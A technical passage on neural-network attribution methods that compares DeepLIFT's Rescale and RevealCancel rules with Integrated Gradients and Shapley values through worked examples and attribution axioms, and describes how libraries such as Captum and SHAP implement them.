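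The groups can also be divided at a value other than zero. In *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) tried a variant that divides the contributions at their mean. They tested it on a single unit, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + 100), with an all-zero reference and 100 random inputs whose values ranged from −1000 to 1000. The variant came much closer to the exact Shapley values than Rescale did, and modestly closer than the original RevealCancel. However, a single-unit test measures only the approximation inside a neuron, not the errors that build up when the chain rule combines several layers.

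### The minimum of two numbers

Rescale and IG give all the credit for min(i₁, i₂) to the smaller input, and the credit switches abruptly at the tie. The network computes the minimum as i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂). For positive inputs and reference (0, 0), the ReLU has Δz⁺ = i₁ and Δz⁻ = −i₂, and the formulas give

Δy⁺ = ½i₁ + ½ReLU(i₁ − i₂)

Δy⁻ = ½ReLU(i₁ − i₂) − ½i₁

The ReLU enters the output with a weight of −1, and i₁ also reaches the output directly. The attribution of i₁ is therefore i₁ − Δy⁺ and that of i₂ is −Δy⁻. Both equal ½[i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂)], which is half the minimum. Some values:

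| Input | Δy⁺ | Δy⁻ | Attribution of i₁ | Attribution of i₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.01, 1) | 0.51 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1.01) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 3) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (3, 1) | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

RevealCancel attributions do not jump at the tie. They never jump in a network with one layer of ReLUs followed by a weighted sum, because an input's contribution can move between the positive and negative groups only as it passes through zero, when there is nothing to reassign.

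It is less clear whether an equal split is the right answer. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function at (1, 3), where IG credits only the first input and a Shapley method credits both equally, and they call the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective".

Suppose a workshop has one bicycle frame and three pairs of wheels, so it can build one bicycle. Another frame would allow a second bicycle, while another pair of wheels would change nothing, and the workshop could lose two pairs and still build one bicycle. IG's answer is therefore more useful for deciding what to buy. But the workshop couldn't build a bicycle without wheels, so someone who wants to know what the bicycle depended on would want to see both parts.

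RevealCancel works better than IG near the tie, where a negligible change can flip IG's attributions. Its weakness far from the tie is that it gives the wheels half the credit whether there are three pairs or a thousand.

Sundararajan and colleagues also object that the number of orders in Shapley methods is enormous for an image, and that these methods evaluate the network on mixtures of input and reference that may be unlike anything in the training data. RevealCancel avoids the first problem by having only two players at each neuron. The second remains in a milder form, because RevealCancel never runs the network on a mixed input but does evaluate f at z0 + Δz⁺ and z0 + Δz⁻, values the neuron might never receive from a real input.

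### Networks f and g again

RevealCancel gives the equivalent networks f and g the same attributions at the point where Rescale gives them different ones. With reference (0, 0) and input (3, 1), the outer unit of g has z0 = 0, Δz⁺ = 2 and Δz⁻ = −1. The two parts of its output change are Δy⁺ = ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 and Δy⁻ = ½ × 0 + ½ × (1 − 2) = −0.5. The positive part comes only from x₁ and the negative part only from x₂, so their attributions are 1.5 and −0.5. In f, z0 = −1 and Δz⁺ = 3, but the attributions are the same.

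The jump at (3, 2) in g disappears as well:

| Input | Output | Rescale on g | RevealCancel on f or g | IG on f or g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 1 | 2, −1 | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| (3, 1.99) | 0.01 | 2, −1.99 | 1.005, −0.995 | 0.03, −0.02 |
| (3, 2.1) | 0 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

In the last row, the output is 0 at both the reference and the input, yet the attributions are 1 and −1. They mean that x₁ would have raised the output if x₂ had not prevented it.

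In these two networks, the outer unit has one positive and one negative input, and each depends on a single feature. The two-player Shapley values at the outer unit are then the Shapley values of the whole function, which cannot depend on the wiring. This does not hold in general. The following two networks compute the same function:

p = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₃))

q = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − ReLU(x₃))

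If x₁ ≥ x₂, the extra ReLU in p changes nothing. If x₁ < x₂, both outputs are 0. With an all-zero reference and the input (3, 1, 1), both networks output 1, and the attributions are:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RevealCancel on p | 1.875 | −0.375 | −0.5 |
| RevealCancel on q | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Rescale or IG, on p or q | 3 | −1 | −1 |

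RevealCancel therefore also violates implementation invariance, but on different networks from Rescale. Rescale satisfies it here because every relevant unit stays active along the whole line from the reference to the input.

In p, the inner unit's positive and negative parts are 2.5 and −0.5. The outer unit treats their sum, 2, as a single positive contribution and scales both parts by the same multiplier, 0.75. Although each unit divides its own change exactly between two players, the attributions for the whole network are not its Shapley values. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) says that DeepLIFT's estimates of Shapley values are biased because of both the chain rule and the approximations at each layer. It cites a comparison in which Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP), a method designed to estimate Shapley values, had a lower bias. Chen and colleagues'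 2019 paper notes that DASP needs many more evaluations of the model.

### A jump from regrouping

RevealCancel removes the jumps at ties but introduces another kind. It puts both parts of a hidden neuron into the group that matches the sign of the neuron's whole contribution. When that sign changes, both parts move to the other group, which usually has a different multiplier.

Let a hidden neuron compute y = x₁ − x₂, and let the output be

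t = ReLU(y + x₃ − x₄ + 0.5)

The reference is all zeros, and the input has x₁ = 3, x₃ = 3 and x₄ = 2. Consider what happens as x₂ rises past 3. At that point y is zero, so the output unit has z0 = 0.5, Δz⁺ = 3 from x₃ and Δz⁻ = −2 from x₄. The formulas give

Δt⁺ = ½(3.5 − 0.5) + ½(1.5 − 0) = 2.25, so m⁺ = 2.25/3 = 0.75

Δt⁻ = ½(0 − 0.5) + ½(1.5 − 3.5) = −1.25, so m⁻ = 1.25/2 = 0.625

Just below x₂ = 3, y is slightly positive and belongs to the positive group, so x₁ gets 3 × 0.75 = 2.25. Just above, y is slightly negative and belongs to the negative group, so x₁ gets 3 × 0.625 = 1.875. The attribution of x₂ jumps from −2.25 to −1.875 at the same moment, so the total stays at 1:

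| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RevealCancel, x₂ just below 3 | 2.25 | −2.25 | 2.25 | −1.25 |
| RevealCancel, x₂ exactly 3 | 2.0625 | −2.0625 | 2.25 | −1.25 |
| RevealCancel, x₂ just above 3 | 1.875 | −1.875 | 2.25 | −1.25 |
| Exact Shapley values at x₂ = 3 | 2.04 | −1.88 | 2.04 | −1.21 |
| Rescale or IG at x₂ = 3 | 3 | −3 | 3 | −2 |

The middle row follows from a convention in the DeepLIFT paper. When y equals its reference value, the difference is zero, so y belongs to neither the positive nor the negative group. As with Rescale, a multiplier of zero would satisfy completeness but give x₁ and x₂ no attribution. Shrikumar and colleagues instead send half of each part to each group, so the multiplier is the average of 0.75 and 0.625, or 0.6875. This gives a sensible value at that point, but the attributions on either side are still 0.375 apart.

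No unit switches on or off in this example. The output unit's pre-activation is about 1.5, well away from its activation boundary, and Rescale and IG vary smoothly. The jump also occurs when y has a nonlinearity. Replacing y with ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 10) and subtracting 10 at the output unit gives the same attributions, because the new unit is on throughout and has its reference activation of 10 when x₁ = x₂.

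This condition is much easier to meet than the one for Rescale, which can jump only if some unit's pre-activation at the reference is exactly zero. For almost any hidden unit that is on at the reference, the other inputs that give it the same activation form a surface in the input space. Crossing this surface causes a jump if later units give positive and negative contributions different multipliers. The size of the jump is the difference between the multipliers times the amounts that cancelled, so it is often small in a network where the attribution is spread over many units. Averaging over several references makes the jumps smaller, since each reference puts the surface in a different place.

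### Noise, and the mixed setting for DNA

The same property that lets RevealCancel find hidden effects can also make it report effects that don't matter. In the first convolutional layer of a DNA network, a unit compares a short stretch of sequence with a motif and fires only if the match is good enough. Suppose the unit's pre-activation is −2 on the reference, and that in a random stretch of DNA, the letters that fit the motif contribute 3 and the others contribute −2.5. The pre-activation is then −1.5, so the unit stays off.

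Rescale gives all these letters zero. The fitting letters alone would have brought the pre-activation to 1, so RevealCancel sets Δy⁺ to ½ × 1 = 0.5 and Δy⁻ to −0.5. The letters therefore get nonzero scores even though the unit stayed off. If the fitting letters had contributed only 1.8, they could not have switched the unit on by themselves, and RevealCancel would also have given zero. But a filter scans nearly 200 positions in a 200-letter sequence, and a network has many filters, so partial matches like these can add up to a noisy background.

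Shrikumar and colleagues use this argument to favour Rescale when a pre-activation below the threshold is merely noise. For their DNA models they therefore used Rescale on the convolutional layers and RevealCancel on the dense layer, where every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. The network has already detected the motifs by that point, and the dense layer combines them. One task was to recognise sequences containing both of two motifs. This resembles taking a minimum, for which Rescale may give one motif all the credit. The same mixture is the default for genomics in kundajelab's code. For handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues used RevealCancel on every layer.

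The formulas provide no way to distinguish a meaningful cancellation from an accidental one. In min(i₁, i₂) at (1, 1.01), the ReLU is off at both the reference and the input, just like the motif detector, but credit must pass through it to be split correctly, half to each input. Choosing a rule for a layer therefore requires some idea of what its inactive units mean. If a first-layer filter is wide enough to cover two neighbouring motifs, one of which blocks the effect of the other, the blocked unit may be off for a reason that the attributions should show but that would not appear under Rescale.

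## Checking the remaining axioms

DeepLIFT also violates the dummy and symmetry axioms because it gives the equivalent networks f and g different attributions. It satisfies completeness and Sensitivity(a) unless the network multiplies activations together, and it satisfies linearity for networks but not for functions. IG satisfies all of these axioms wherever its integral exists. Both methods violate a 2026 axiom about duplicated features, which no method can satisfy together with completeness, dummy and linearity.

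### Completeness and Sensitivity(a)

DeepLIFT satisfies completeness for networks of weighted sums and one-input nonlinearities, so it also satisfies Sensitivity(a). Each attribution is a multiplier times the feature's difference-from-reference, so a feature that equals its reference value gets zero. If only one feature differs, completeness requires that it get the entire change in output.

If DeepLIFT uses the ordinary derivative for a product of activations, its attributions can violate completeness. Ancona and colleagues' function ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂) shows how large the error is.

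With reference (0, 0) and input (3, 1), the first factor rises from 0 to 2 and the second from 0 to 1, so the output rises from 0 to 2. At the input, the product's derivatives with respect to the two factors are 1 and 2, and the Rescale multipliers of the two ReLUs are 2/3 and 1. The attributions are

- x₁: 1 × 2/3 × 3 = 2
- x₂: 2 × 1 × 1 = 2

The attributions sum to 4, twice the change in output. In general, if the factors a and b change by Δa and Δb, this calculation assigns bΔa + aΔb, which differs from the true change by ΔaΔb. Here the difference is 2 × 1 = 2. There is no error if only one factor changes.

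IG moves the input along the line (3α, α). The output stays at zero until α = 1/3, and after that its slope is α with respect to x₁ and 3α − 1 with respect to x₂. The attributions are

- x₁: 3 × ∫ α dα from 1/3 to 1 = 4/3
- x₂: 1 × ∫ (3α − 1) dα from 1/3 to 1 = 2/3

The attributions sum to 2, as completeness requires. DeepLIFT's 2016 averaging rule for products gives 1 and 1, which also sum to 2 but divide the credit differently.

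Sensitivity(a) can fail for the same reason. Suppose a network with one feature computes x × (2 − x), the reference is x = 0, and the input is x = 1. The output rises from 0 to 1, but with ordinary derivatives the first factor contributes 1 and the second −1, so x gets zero attribution. The averaging rule gives an attribution of 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.

Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT diverged from IG and failed to produce meaningful results on recurrent networks with multiplicative gates. Anyone using DeepLIFT on such a network needs a proper rule for products. Unlike the violations below, a missing rule usually shows up when the user adds up the attributions.

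### Dummy and symmetry

A network can contain f and g side by side and subtract one from the other:

H(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁ + x₂ + f(x₁, x₃) − g(x₁, x₃)

Since f and g always have the same output, H equals x₁ + x₂. With an all-zero reference and the input (3, 3, 1), the attributions are:

| Part of the network | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| f(x₁, x₃) | 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
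| −g(x₁, x₃) | −2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| DeepLIFT, whole network | 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 6 |
| IG, whole network | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

The output never depends on x₃, but DeepLIFT gives it 0.5, which violates the dummy axiom. The inputs x₁ and x₂ have equal values and references, and swapping them never changes the output, but DeepLIFT gives them 2.5 and 3, which violates symmetry. The attributions still sum to 6, so a completeness check would not reveal either error. The errors are larger at (12, 12, 10), where DeepLIFT gives 7, 12 and 5.

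IG passes both tests. The slope with respect to x₃ is zero everywhere, so its average is zero. x₁ and x₂ are equal all along IG's line, and at such points a symmetric function has the same slope with respect to each.

DeepLIFT gives zero to a feature that has no connection to the output, or whose effects cancel in a weighted sum before reaching any nonlinearity. The dummy axiom fails only when the effects pass through nonlinearities in different ways and cancel afterwards. A trained network probably won't contain exact copies of f and g, but DeepLIFT could still give a noticeable score to a feature with almost no influence if its effects nearly cancel.

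DeepLIFT either satisfies both the dummy axiom and implementation invariance or violates both. Suppose a network's output does not depend on x₃. Replacing x₃ with its reference value inside the network produces an equivalent network that ignores x₃, and DeepLIFT gives x₃ zero attribution in that network. Implementation invariance would then require DeepLIFT to give x₃ zero attribution in the original network too.

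The argument also works in reverse. If two equivalent networks get different attributions, subtracting one from the other produces a network that always outputs zero but has nonzero attributions. For f − g at (3, 1), the attributions are −0.5 and 0.5.

Symmetry would also follow from implementation invariance. Swapping the connections of two interchangeable features leaves the function unchanged. If the features have equal values and equal references, the swap also exchanges their DeepLIFT attributions. Implementation invariance would require each feature's attribution to stay the same after the swap, so the two attributions would have to be equal.

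RevealCancel fixes this example because it gives f and g the same attributions at (3, 1). But the same problem occurs with p and q, the networks on which RevealCancel violates implementation invariance. The network p − q always outputs zero, yet at (3, 1, 1) RevealCancel gives x₁ −0.125 and x₂ 0.125.

### Linearity for networks and for functions

If two networks F and G feed a weighted sum aF + bG, the Linear rule gives their outputs the multipliers a and b. The chain rule then makes each feature's attribution a times its attribution in F plus b times its attribution in G, provided that both networks use the same reference. The row-by-row calculation for H relies on this property.

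The linearity axiom, however, is about functions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn define an attribution method as a rule that takes an input, a reference and a function. DeepLIFT does not fit this definition because it also depends on how a network computes the function. The function f + g, for example, has no single DeepLIFT attribution. A network that runs f and g side by side and adds their outputs gets attributions of 3.5 and −1.5 at (3, 1). A network that doubles the output of f computes the same function, since f + g = 2f, but gets 3 and −1. IG gives 3 and −1 for both networks.

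Lundstrom and colleagues note that one could widen the definition to include the network's implementation. DeepLIFT then satisfies linearity when the given networks themselves are combined. But if someone trains a single network to reproduce the average output of several others, its DeepLIFT attributions need not be the average of theirs, even if it reproduces that output perfectly.

### Why the axioms point to path methods

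IG is one of the path methods, which average gradients along a route from the reference to the input. To support IG, Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness together, and that only IG among path methods satisfies symmetry.

The first claim comes from a 2004 theorem by the economist Eric Friedman about sharing the cost of a joint project. The cost depends on how much each participant demands, and the theorem characterises the ways of dividing it that satisfy certain axioms. Participants correspond to features, the cost to the network's output, and zero demand to the reference. Under this correspondence, IG is the Aumann–Shapley cost-sharing method.

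A lemma by Lundstrom and colleagues helps explain why gradients appear. Suppose two differentiable functions F and G have the same slope with respect to x₁ everywhere. Then F − G does not depend on x₁, so x₁ gets zero attribution in F − G by the dummy axiom. By linearity, x₁ must have the same attribution in F as in G. Therefore, if a method satisfies both axioms, its attribution to x₁ depends on the function only through the function's slope with respect to x₁ at each point.

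The route of a path method may depend on the input and the reference but not on the function or the network. DeepLIFT violates this condition because its attributions for f and g correspond to different routes.

### Corrections to the uniqueness claim

Friedman's theorem assumes that greater demand never lowers the cost and that no participant pays a negative share. But a network's output can fall as a feature's value rises, and attributions can be negative. Lundstrom and colleagues showed in 2022 that the theorem therefore does not apply to neural networks, and that the claim based on it is false.

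The problem comes from routes that double back. Friedman's theorem covers only monotone routes, on which each feature moves in one direction, and averages of such routes. Other routes satisfy the same four axioms. Take F = x₁x₂ with reference (0, ½) and input (1, ½), so that only x₁ changes and the output rises by ½:

| Route | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, as in IG | ½ | 0 |
| Raise x₂ to 1, then x₁ to 1, then lower x₂ to ½ | 1 | −½ |
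| Lower x₂ to 0, then raise x₁ to 1, then x₂ to ½ | 0 | ½ |

All three pairs sum to ½. The last route violates Sensitivity(a) because it assigns all the credit to a feature whose value is the same in the input and the reference. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that completeness guarantees Sensitivity(a) for monotone routes but not in general.

The 2022 paper repairs the theorem by adding an axiom, *non-decreasing positivity*, which forbids negative attributions when the output never falls along any monotone route from the reference to the input. The second route in the table violates this axiom. The only methods that satisfy it together with completeness, linearity and dummy are monotone path methods and averages of them. (Implementation invariance is already part of the definition of a method.) The paper leaves open whether the original four axioms alone allow only path methods of some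 kind.

DeepLIFT also violates non-decreasing positivity. The output of f − g is always zero, so it never decreases, but DeepLIFT gives x₁ an attribution of −0.5 at (3, 1).

The second claim, that symmetry singles out IG, also needed correcting. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that Shapley values, which average over many routes, satisfy all the axioms too, so they claimed uniqueness only among methods that use a single route. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that Lerma and Lucas found counterexamples to this narrower claim in 2021. The symmetry axiom applies only when two interchangeable features have equal values and equal references, so a method can follow IG's straight line in those cases and a different route in all others.

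For two features, one such method uses the straight line if the features have equal values and equal references, and otherwise changes x₁ first and then x₂. It satisfies every axiom in the 2017 paper, and at (3, 1) it gives 2 and −1 for both f and g, the same attributions that DeepLIFT gives for g. The axioms require f and g to get the same attributions, but not necessarily IG's 1.5 and −0.5.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn exclude such methods with *affine scale invariance*, which requires that attributions stay the same when a feature's units change, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The method above violates this axiom. Measuring x₂ in units a third as large turns the input (3, 1) into (3, 3), so the route becomes a straight line and the attributions change to 1.5 and −0.5. Affine scale invariance forces the route to keep the same shape for all inputs and references. IG is the only method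 with a single monotone route that satisfies both this axiom and symmetry.

DeepLIFT satisfies affine scale invariance if the network's first layer adjusts for the change of units. That layer's weights on the feature shrink by the same factor as the feature's difference-from-reference grows, so every contribution stays the same.

The paper also proves that IG is unique under other sets of axioms. One set replaces symmetry with proportionality, which requires each attribution to be proportional to the feature's value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero. Another result starts from the attributions for products of powers. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at (2, 2) with reference (0, 0), IG gives x₁ 100/101 of the output because 100 of the product's 101 factors are x₁. Shapley values give each feature half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive, but one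 can defend it because setting either feature to zero would make the output zero.

They doubt that a single best attribution method exists, since in cost sharing no method can satisfy every desirable property. Sarpong and Commey similarly describe choosing a method as choosing which axioms to keep. This is a reasonable view of the choice between IG and Shapley values, which satisfy different but coherent sets of axioms. It does less to justify DeepLIFT, which violates dummy and symmetry in exchange for speed rather than a competing axiom.

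Adding more axioms can also create conflicts. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) proposes "No-Cancellation Completeness", which applies completeness to the absolute values of the attributions so that positive and negative scores cannot cancel. A strict version is incompatible with the older axioms. For x₁ − x₂ at (1, 1) with reference (0, 0), the dummy, linearity and completeness axioms together require attributions of 1 and −1. Their absolute values sum to 2, but the output is 0 at both points.

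### Duplicated features

Sengupta and colleagues argue that an explanation should not depend on whether a dataset records the same information twice. If a model receives the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, for example, the extra column should not change which factors look important. They call this axiom redundancy-collapse consistency and conclude that DeepLIFT violates it in general.

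The formal statement compares two explanations. The first is computed on the original input, and the duplicate feature's score is then deleted. The second is computed on a shortened input, in which the duplicate has been merged into the feature it copies. The two explanations must converge as the two features become identical.

This cannot work for attributions that must sum to the change in output. Suppose a model has two identical features, its output rises by 10, and the features score 4 and 6. Deleting the second score leaves 4. But if the merged model has the same outputs, its only feature must score 10 by completeness. The two explanations agree only if the deleted score was zero. Since either feature could count as the duplicate, both scores would have to be zero, but they must sum to 10.

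The paper's proof that DeepLIFT fails uses a different requirement, that identical features get equal scores. Its counterexample is the linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with a reference of zero. If x₁ = x₂ = 1, DeepLIFT gives scores of w₁ and w₂, which are unequal unless w₁ = w₂. IG also gives w₁ and w₂.

So does every method that satisfies dummy, completeness and linearity. Dummy and completeness assign all of w₁x₁ to x₁ and all of w₂x₂ to x₂, and linearity then determines the attributions for the sum. The counterexample is therefore not specific to DeepLIFT.

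Sengupta and colleagues prove that IG gives two features equal scores if the model treats them interchangeably and they have equal values in both the input and the reference. DeepLIFT guarantees equal scores only if the network's wiring also treats the two features alike. In H, the function treats x₁ and x₂ interchangeably, but their DeepLIFT scores are 2.5 and 3.

In an experiment with movement-sensor data, Sengupta and colleagues duplicated one sensor axis. IG scored the original 0.42 and the copy 0.40, while DeepLIFT scored them 0.38 and 0.36. They count splitting the credit this way as a failure, yet their proof about DeepLIFT requires nearly equal scores. Their own method, MCIR, does best in their benchmark, with zero error by construction. MCIR measures how much information a feature adds beyond closely correlated ones. An exact copy adds nothing, so by this formula the original and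 the copy both score zero. This avoids the contradiction above by giving up completeness.

Whether identical features should get equal scores depends on what the user wants to explain. If a model uses the Celsius column and ignores the Fahrenheit column, the dummy axiom gives the Fahrenheit column a score of zero, which correctly describes the model. Equal scores would instead reflect that both columns contain the same information. That could be useful to someone deciding which measurements to collect, but it would hide which column the model uses.

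A better requirement for complete attributions is that the scores of identical features sum to the score of the merged feature. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule satisfies this because, when one input replaces two identical ones and keeps both sets of connections, its multiplier is the sum of the two old multipliers and its difference-from-reference is unchanged. IG satisfies it too, because the slope with respect to the merged feature is the sum of the two old slopes.

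RevealCancel does not always preserve the total score when features are merged. For ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − x₃) at (1, 1, 2) with an all-zero reference, it gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of −1/3, which sum to 2/3. Merging x₁ and x₂ into u = 2x₁ − x₂ turns the unit into ReLU(u − x₃), and u scores only ½. The totals differ because RevealCancel handles positive and negative contributions separately, and merging replaces contributions of 2 and −1 with a single contribution of 1.

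With Rescale or IG, a user can add up the scores of duplicated columns. The total for temperature will be the same whether the model receives one column or two, as long as the model computes the same function of temperature and, for DeepLIFT, the rest of the network is also unchanged.

### The axioms side by side

The entries for IG assume that its integral exists, and those for DeepLIFT assume the Rescale rule.

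| Axiom | DeepLIFT | IG |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Yes for sums and one-input nonlinearities; products and max-pooling need suitable rules | Yes |
| Sensitivity(a) | Yes, under the same conditions | Yes |
| Implementation invariance | No | Yes |
| Dummy | No | Yes |
| Symmetry | No | Yes |
| Linearity | Yes for adding given networks; undefined for adding functions | Yes |
| Non-decreasing positivity | No | Yes |
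| Affine scale invariance | Yes, if the first layer absorbs the change of units | Yes |
| Equal scores for identical features | Only if the wiring and reference treat them alike | Only if the function and reference treat them alike |
| Scores of identical features sum to the merged feature's score | Yes | Yes |
| Continuity in ReLU networks | Can fail where a unit's pre-activation is zero on both the reference and the input | Can fail where the line from the reference runs along a kink |

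## Running DeepLIFT in software and checking its output

A library can apply DeepLIFT's rules only to operations it recognises. For any other operation it usually uses the ordinary gradient, sometimes without a warning, and the resulting attributions can be wrong but look plausible. Most of these errors can be caught by checking whether the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the reference, but other tests are needed to find credit wrongly divided among the input features.

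### Which rule each library runs

The original DeepLIFT implementation, kundajelab's deeplift package, offers the widest choice of rules, but it was last updated about four years ago. kundajelab tested it with the neural-network frameworks Keras 2.2.4 (2018) and TensorFlow 1.14.0 (2019). The README refers people with unsupported models to other libraries, including Captum and SHAP.

Captum, Meta's library for explaining PyTorch models, implements only DeepLIFT's Rescale rule. According to its documentation, a later release will support RevealCancel. SHAP, a Python library for Shapley-value explanations, implements a version of DeepLIFT in its DeepExplainer class. SHAP's developers note in *deep_tf.py*, an older version of the TensorFlow code, that their implementation does not use RevealCancel. Unlike the original method, SHAP uses Shapley formulas for operations such as products, divisions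 and maxima.

The tangermeme library for DNA models also uses Rescale. Its developers wrote their own implementation for version 0.2.0, partly to fix problems with pooling layers in Captum, according to its *Release History*. The R package innsight, described in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, needs no Python and lets users choose either Rescale or RevealCancel.

| Library | Models | Rule |
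|---|---|---|
| deeplift | Older Keras and TensorFlow | Rescale, RevealCancel or a mixture |
| Captum | PyTorch | Rescale |
| SHAP's DeepExplainer | TensorFlow, Keras and PyTorch | Rescale, with Shapley formulas for products and similar operations |
| tangermeme | PyTorch models of DNA | Rescale |
| innsight | R models from keras, torch or neuralnet | Rescale or RevealCancel |

### How Captum computes the multipliers

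Captum stacks the input and the reference into one batch, so a single forward pass gives both z and z0 at every nonlinearity. On the backward pass, Captum replaces each nonlinearity's slope with its Rescale multiplier. If the user supplies no reference, Captum uses all zeros.

When z and z0 differ by less than 10⁻¹⁰, Captum uses the ordinary gradient instead. For a ReLU at exactly zero, that gradient is 0, so i₁ gets all the credit for min(i₁, i₂) at the tie (1, 1).

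The threshold of 10⁻¹⁰ is very low for the 32-bit numbers that most networks use. Just above 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart. If a sigmoid's pre-activation moves from 1 to the next number up, the slope is about 0.20, but the output, about 0.73, can change only in steps of 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the computed multiplier is likely to be 0 or 0.5. This matters if the unit's inputs have changed a lot but the changes cancelled out, and a completeness check would not reveal it. tangermeme's threshold of 10⁻⁶ avoids the problem, and Captum users can raise theirs. ReLUs that are on in both runs are safe at any threshold, because their output changes by exactly as much as their pre-activation.

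### Rules for functional operations

PyTorch programmers can write an activation either as a module, which is a named part of the network, or as a function call. Captum originally attached its rules only to modules, so activations written as function calls kept their ordinary gradients. When network f is written with function calls, this gives attributions of 3 and −1 at (3, 1) instead of 1.5 and −0.5.

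Captum's current code also intercepts many function calls, including common activations, exponentials, squares, max-pooling, softmax, products and divisions. It applies DeepLIFT's 2016 averaging rule to products of two changing values and to matrix products, which attention layers use.

The list still omits SiLU, PyTorch's built-in layer normalisation, and the single function call that many transformers use for the whole attention calculation. These get ordinary gradients, so a transformer's attributions can violate completeness even though Captum has a rule for matrix products.

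The code also seems able, in rare cases, to apply the matrix-product rule to a trained weight matrix by mistake. It applies the rule if both matrices require gradients and have the same, even number of rows, and a weight matrix can meet this condition by chance. With one input of two features, for example, the paired batch and the weight matrix both have two rows. If the weights are 3 and −1 and the input moves from (0, 0) to (2, 1), the output changes by 5. The rule would replace both weights with their average, 1, and give attributions of 2 and 1, which sum to only 3. PyTorch's standard linear layer avoids this because it uses a different function call.

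### Max-pooling and softmax

Captum's max-pooling rule gives all the credit for a change in the maximum to one neuron. This is the neuron with the largest activation on the input if the maximum rises, or on the reference if it falls. The rule satisfies completeness, but the credit can still jump when two neurons tie.

A programmer can also take the maximum of two values with PyTorch's maximum function, for which Captum uses the Shapley formula, or with a ReLU. Suppose the values are a = 0 and b = 1 on the reference. Captum's rules then give a and b the following contributions on either side of a tie:

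| Code for the maximum | a = 2.01, b = 2 | a = 2, b = 2.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling | 1.01, 0 | 0, 1.01 |
| Maximum function | 0.51, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.51 |
| b + ReLU(a − b) | 0.02, 0.99 | 0, 1.01 |

All three versions satisfy completeness. They also compute the same function, so this is another violation of implementation invariance, caused by a choice that most programmers would consider a matter of style.

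The problem is worse for softmax, because Captum's rule for the softmax module pairs each probability only with its own logit. Suppose two logits rise from (0, 0) to (3, 1), which raises the first class's probability from 0.50 to 0.88. The change in the first logit increased this probability and the change in the second reduced it, so IG gives them 0.57 and −0.19. Captum's rule gives the first logit 0.38 and the second 0.

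Its rule for the softmax function gives the two logits attributions of 0 and 0.38. The softmax calculation first subtracts the largest logit from both, a standard way to avoid very large numbers. The shifted logits go from (0, 0) to (0, −2), so only the second appears to change. The rule therefore attributes the whole rise to the second logit, even though the actual change in that logit made the rise smaller. SHAP's older TensorFlow code breaks up the softmax in the same way.

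Both results add up to the correct total, so both pass the completeness check. Users can avoid this error at the output by computing attributions for the logits, but they cannot skip the softmax inside attention layers.

### DeepSHAP and computing cost

DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT's attributions over a set of references, so the averaged attributions sum to the model's output minus its average output on the references. The original version of DeepSHAP averaged the references first and used that average as its only reference, which can give a different answer. Chen and colleagues corrected this in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2019).

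The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of references, while the random error from choosing them shrinks only with the square root of that number. Going from 100 references to 1,000 therefore takes ten times as much computation and reduces the error by a factor of about three. SHAP's developers describe 100 as enough for a good estimate of the average output and 1,000 as enough for a very good one.

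One way to compare how much computation DeepLIFT and IG need is to count the examples each sends forward and backward through the network. DeepLIFT needs one backward pass per reference, but in Captum that pass includes both the input and the reference, so each pair counts as two examples. IG needs one example per step, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300 steps.

| Method | References | Examples processed |
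|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSHAP, tangermeme's default | 20 | 40 |
| DeepSHAP | 100 | 200 |
| DeepSHAP | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| IG | 1 | 20 to 300 |
| IG | 20 | 400 to 6,000 |

With the same references, IG therefore takes roughly 10 to 150 times as much compute as DeepLIFT. But DeepSHAP with 100 references takes about as much compute as IG with one reference and 200 steps. Someone with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between using more references and taking more steps along the line from a single reference.

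Averaging can also use a lot of memory. Captum puts every input-reference pair into a single batch, so 10 inputs with 20 references become 200 pairs, or 400 examples. tangermeme can process a few pairs at a time and average at the end, with the same result.

### How runs go wrong

Captum stops with an error when a network uses the same ReLU module twice. It stores a module's pre-activation and activation on the module itself, so the module can hold only one set of values. The backward pass deletes that set after the first use, so the values are missing at the second. A ReLU has no weights, so the user can give each use its own module.

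Operations that overwrite their own input can also cause errors. In *Backward hook with shap.DeepExplainer on simple models with PyTorch*, a user reports that one such operation stopped DeepExplainer on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Turning off the setting that makes the ReLUs overwrite their inputs usually fixes this.

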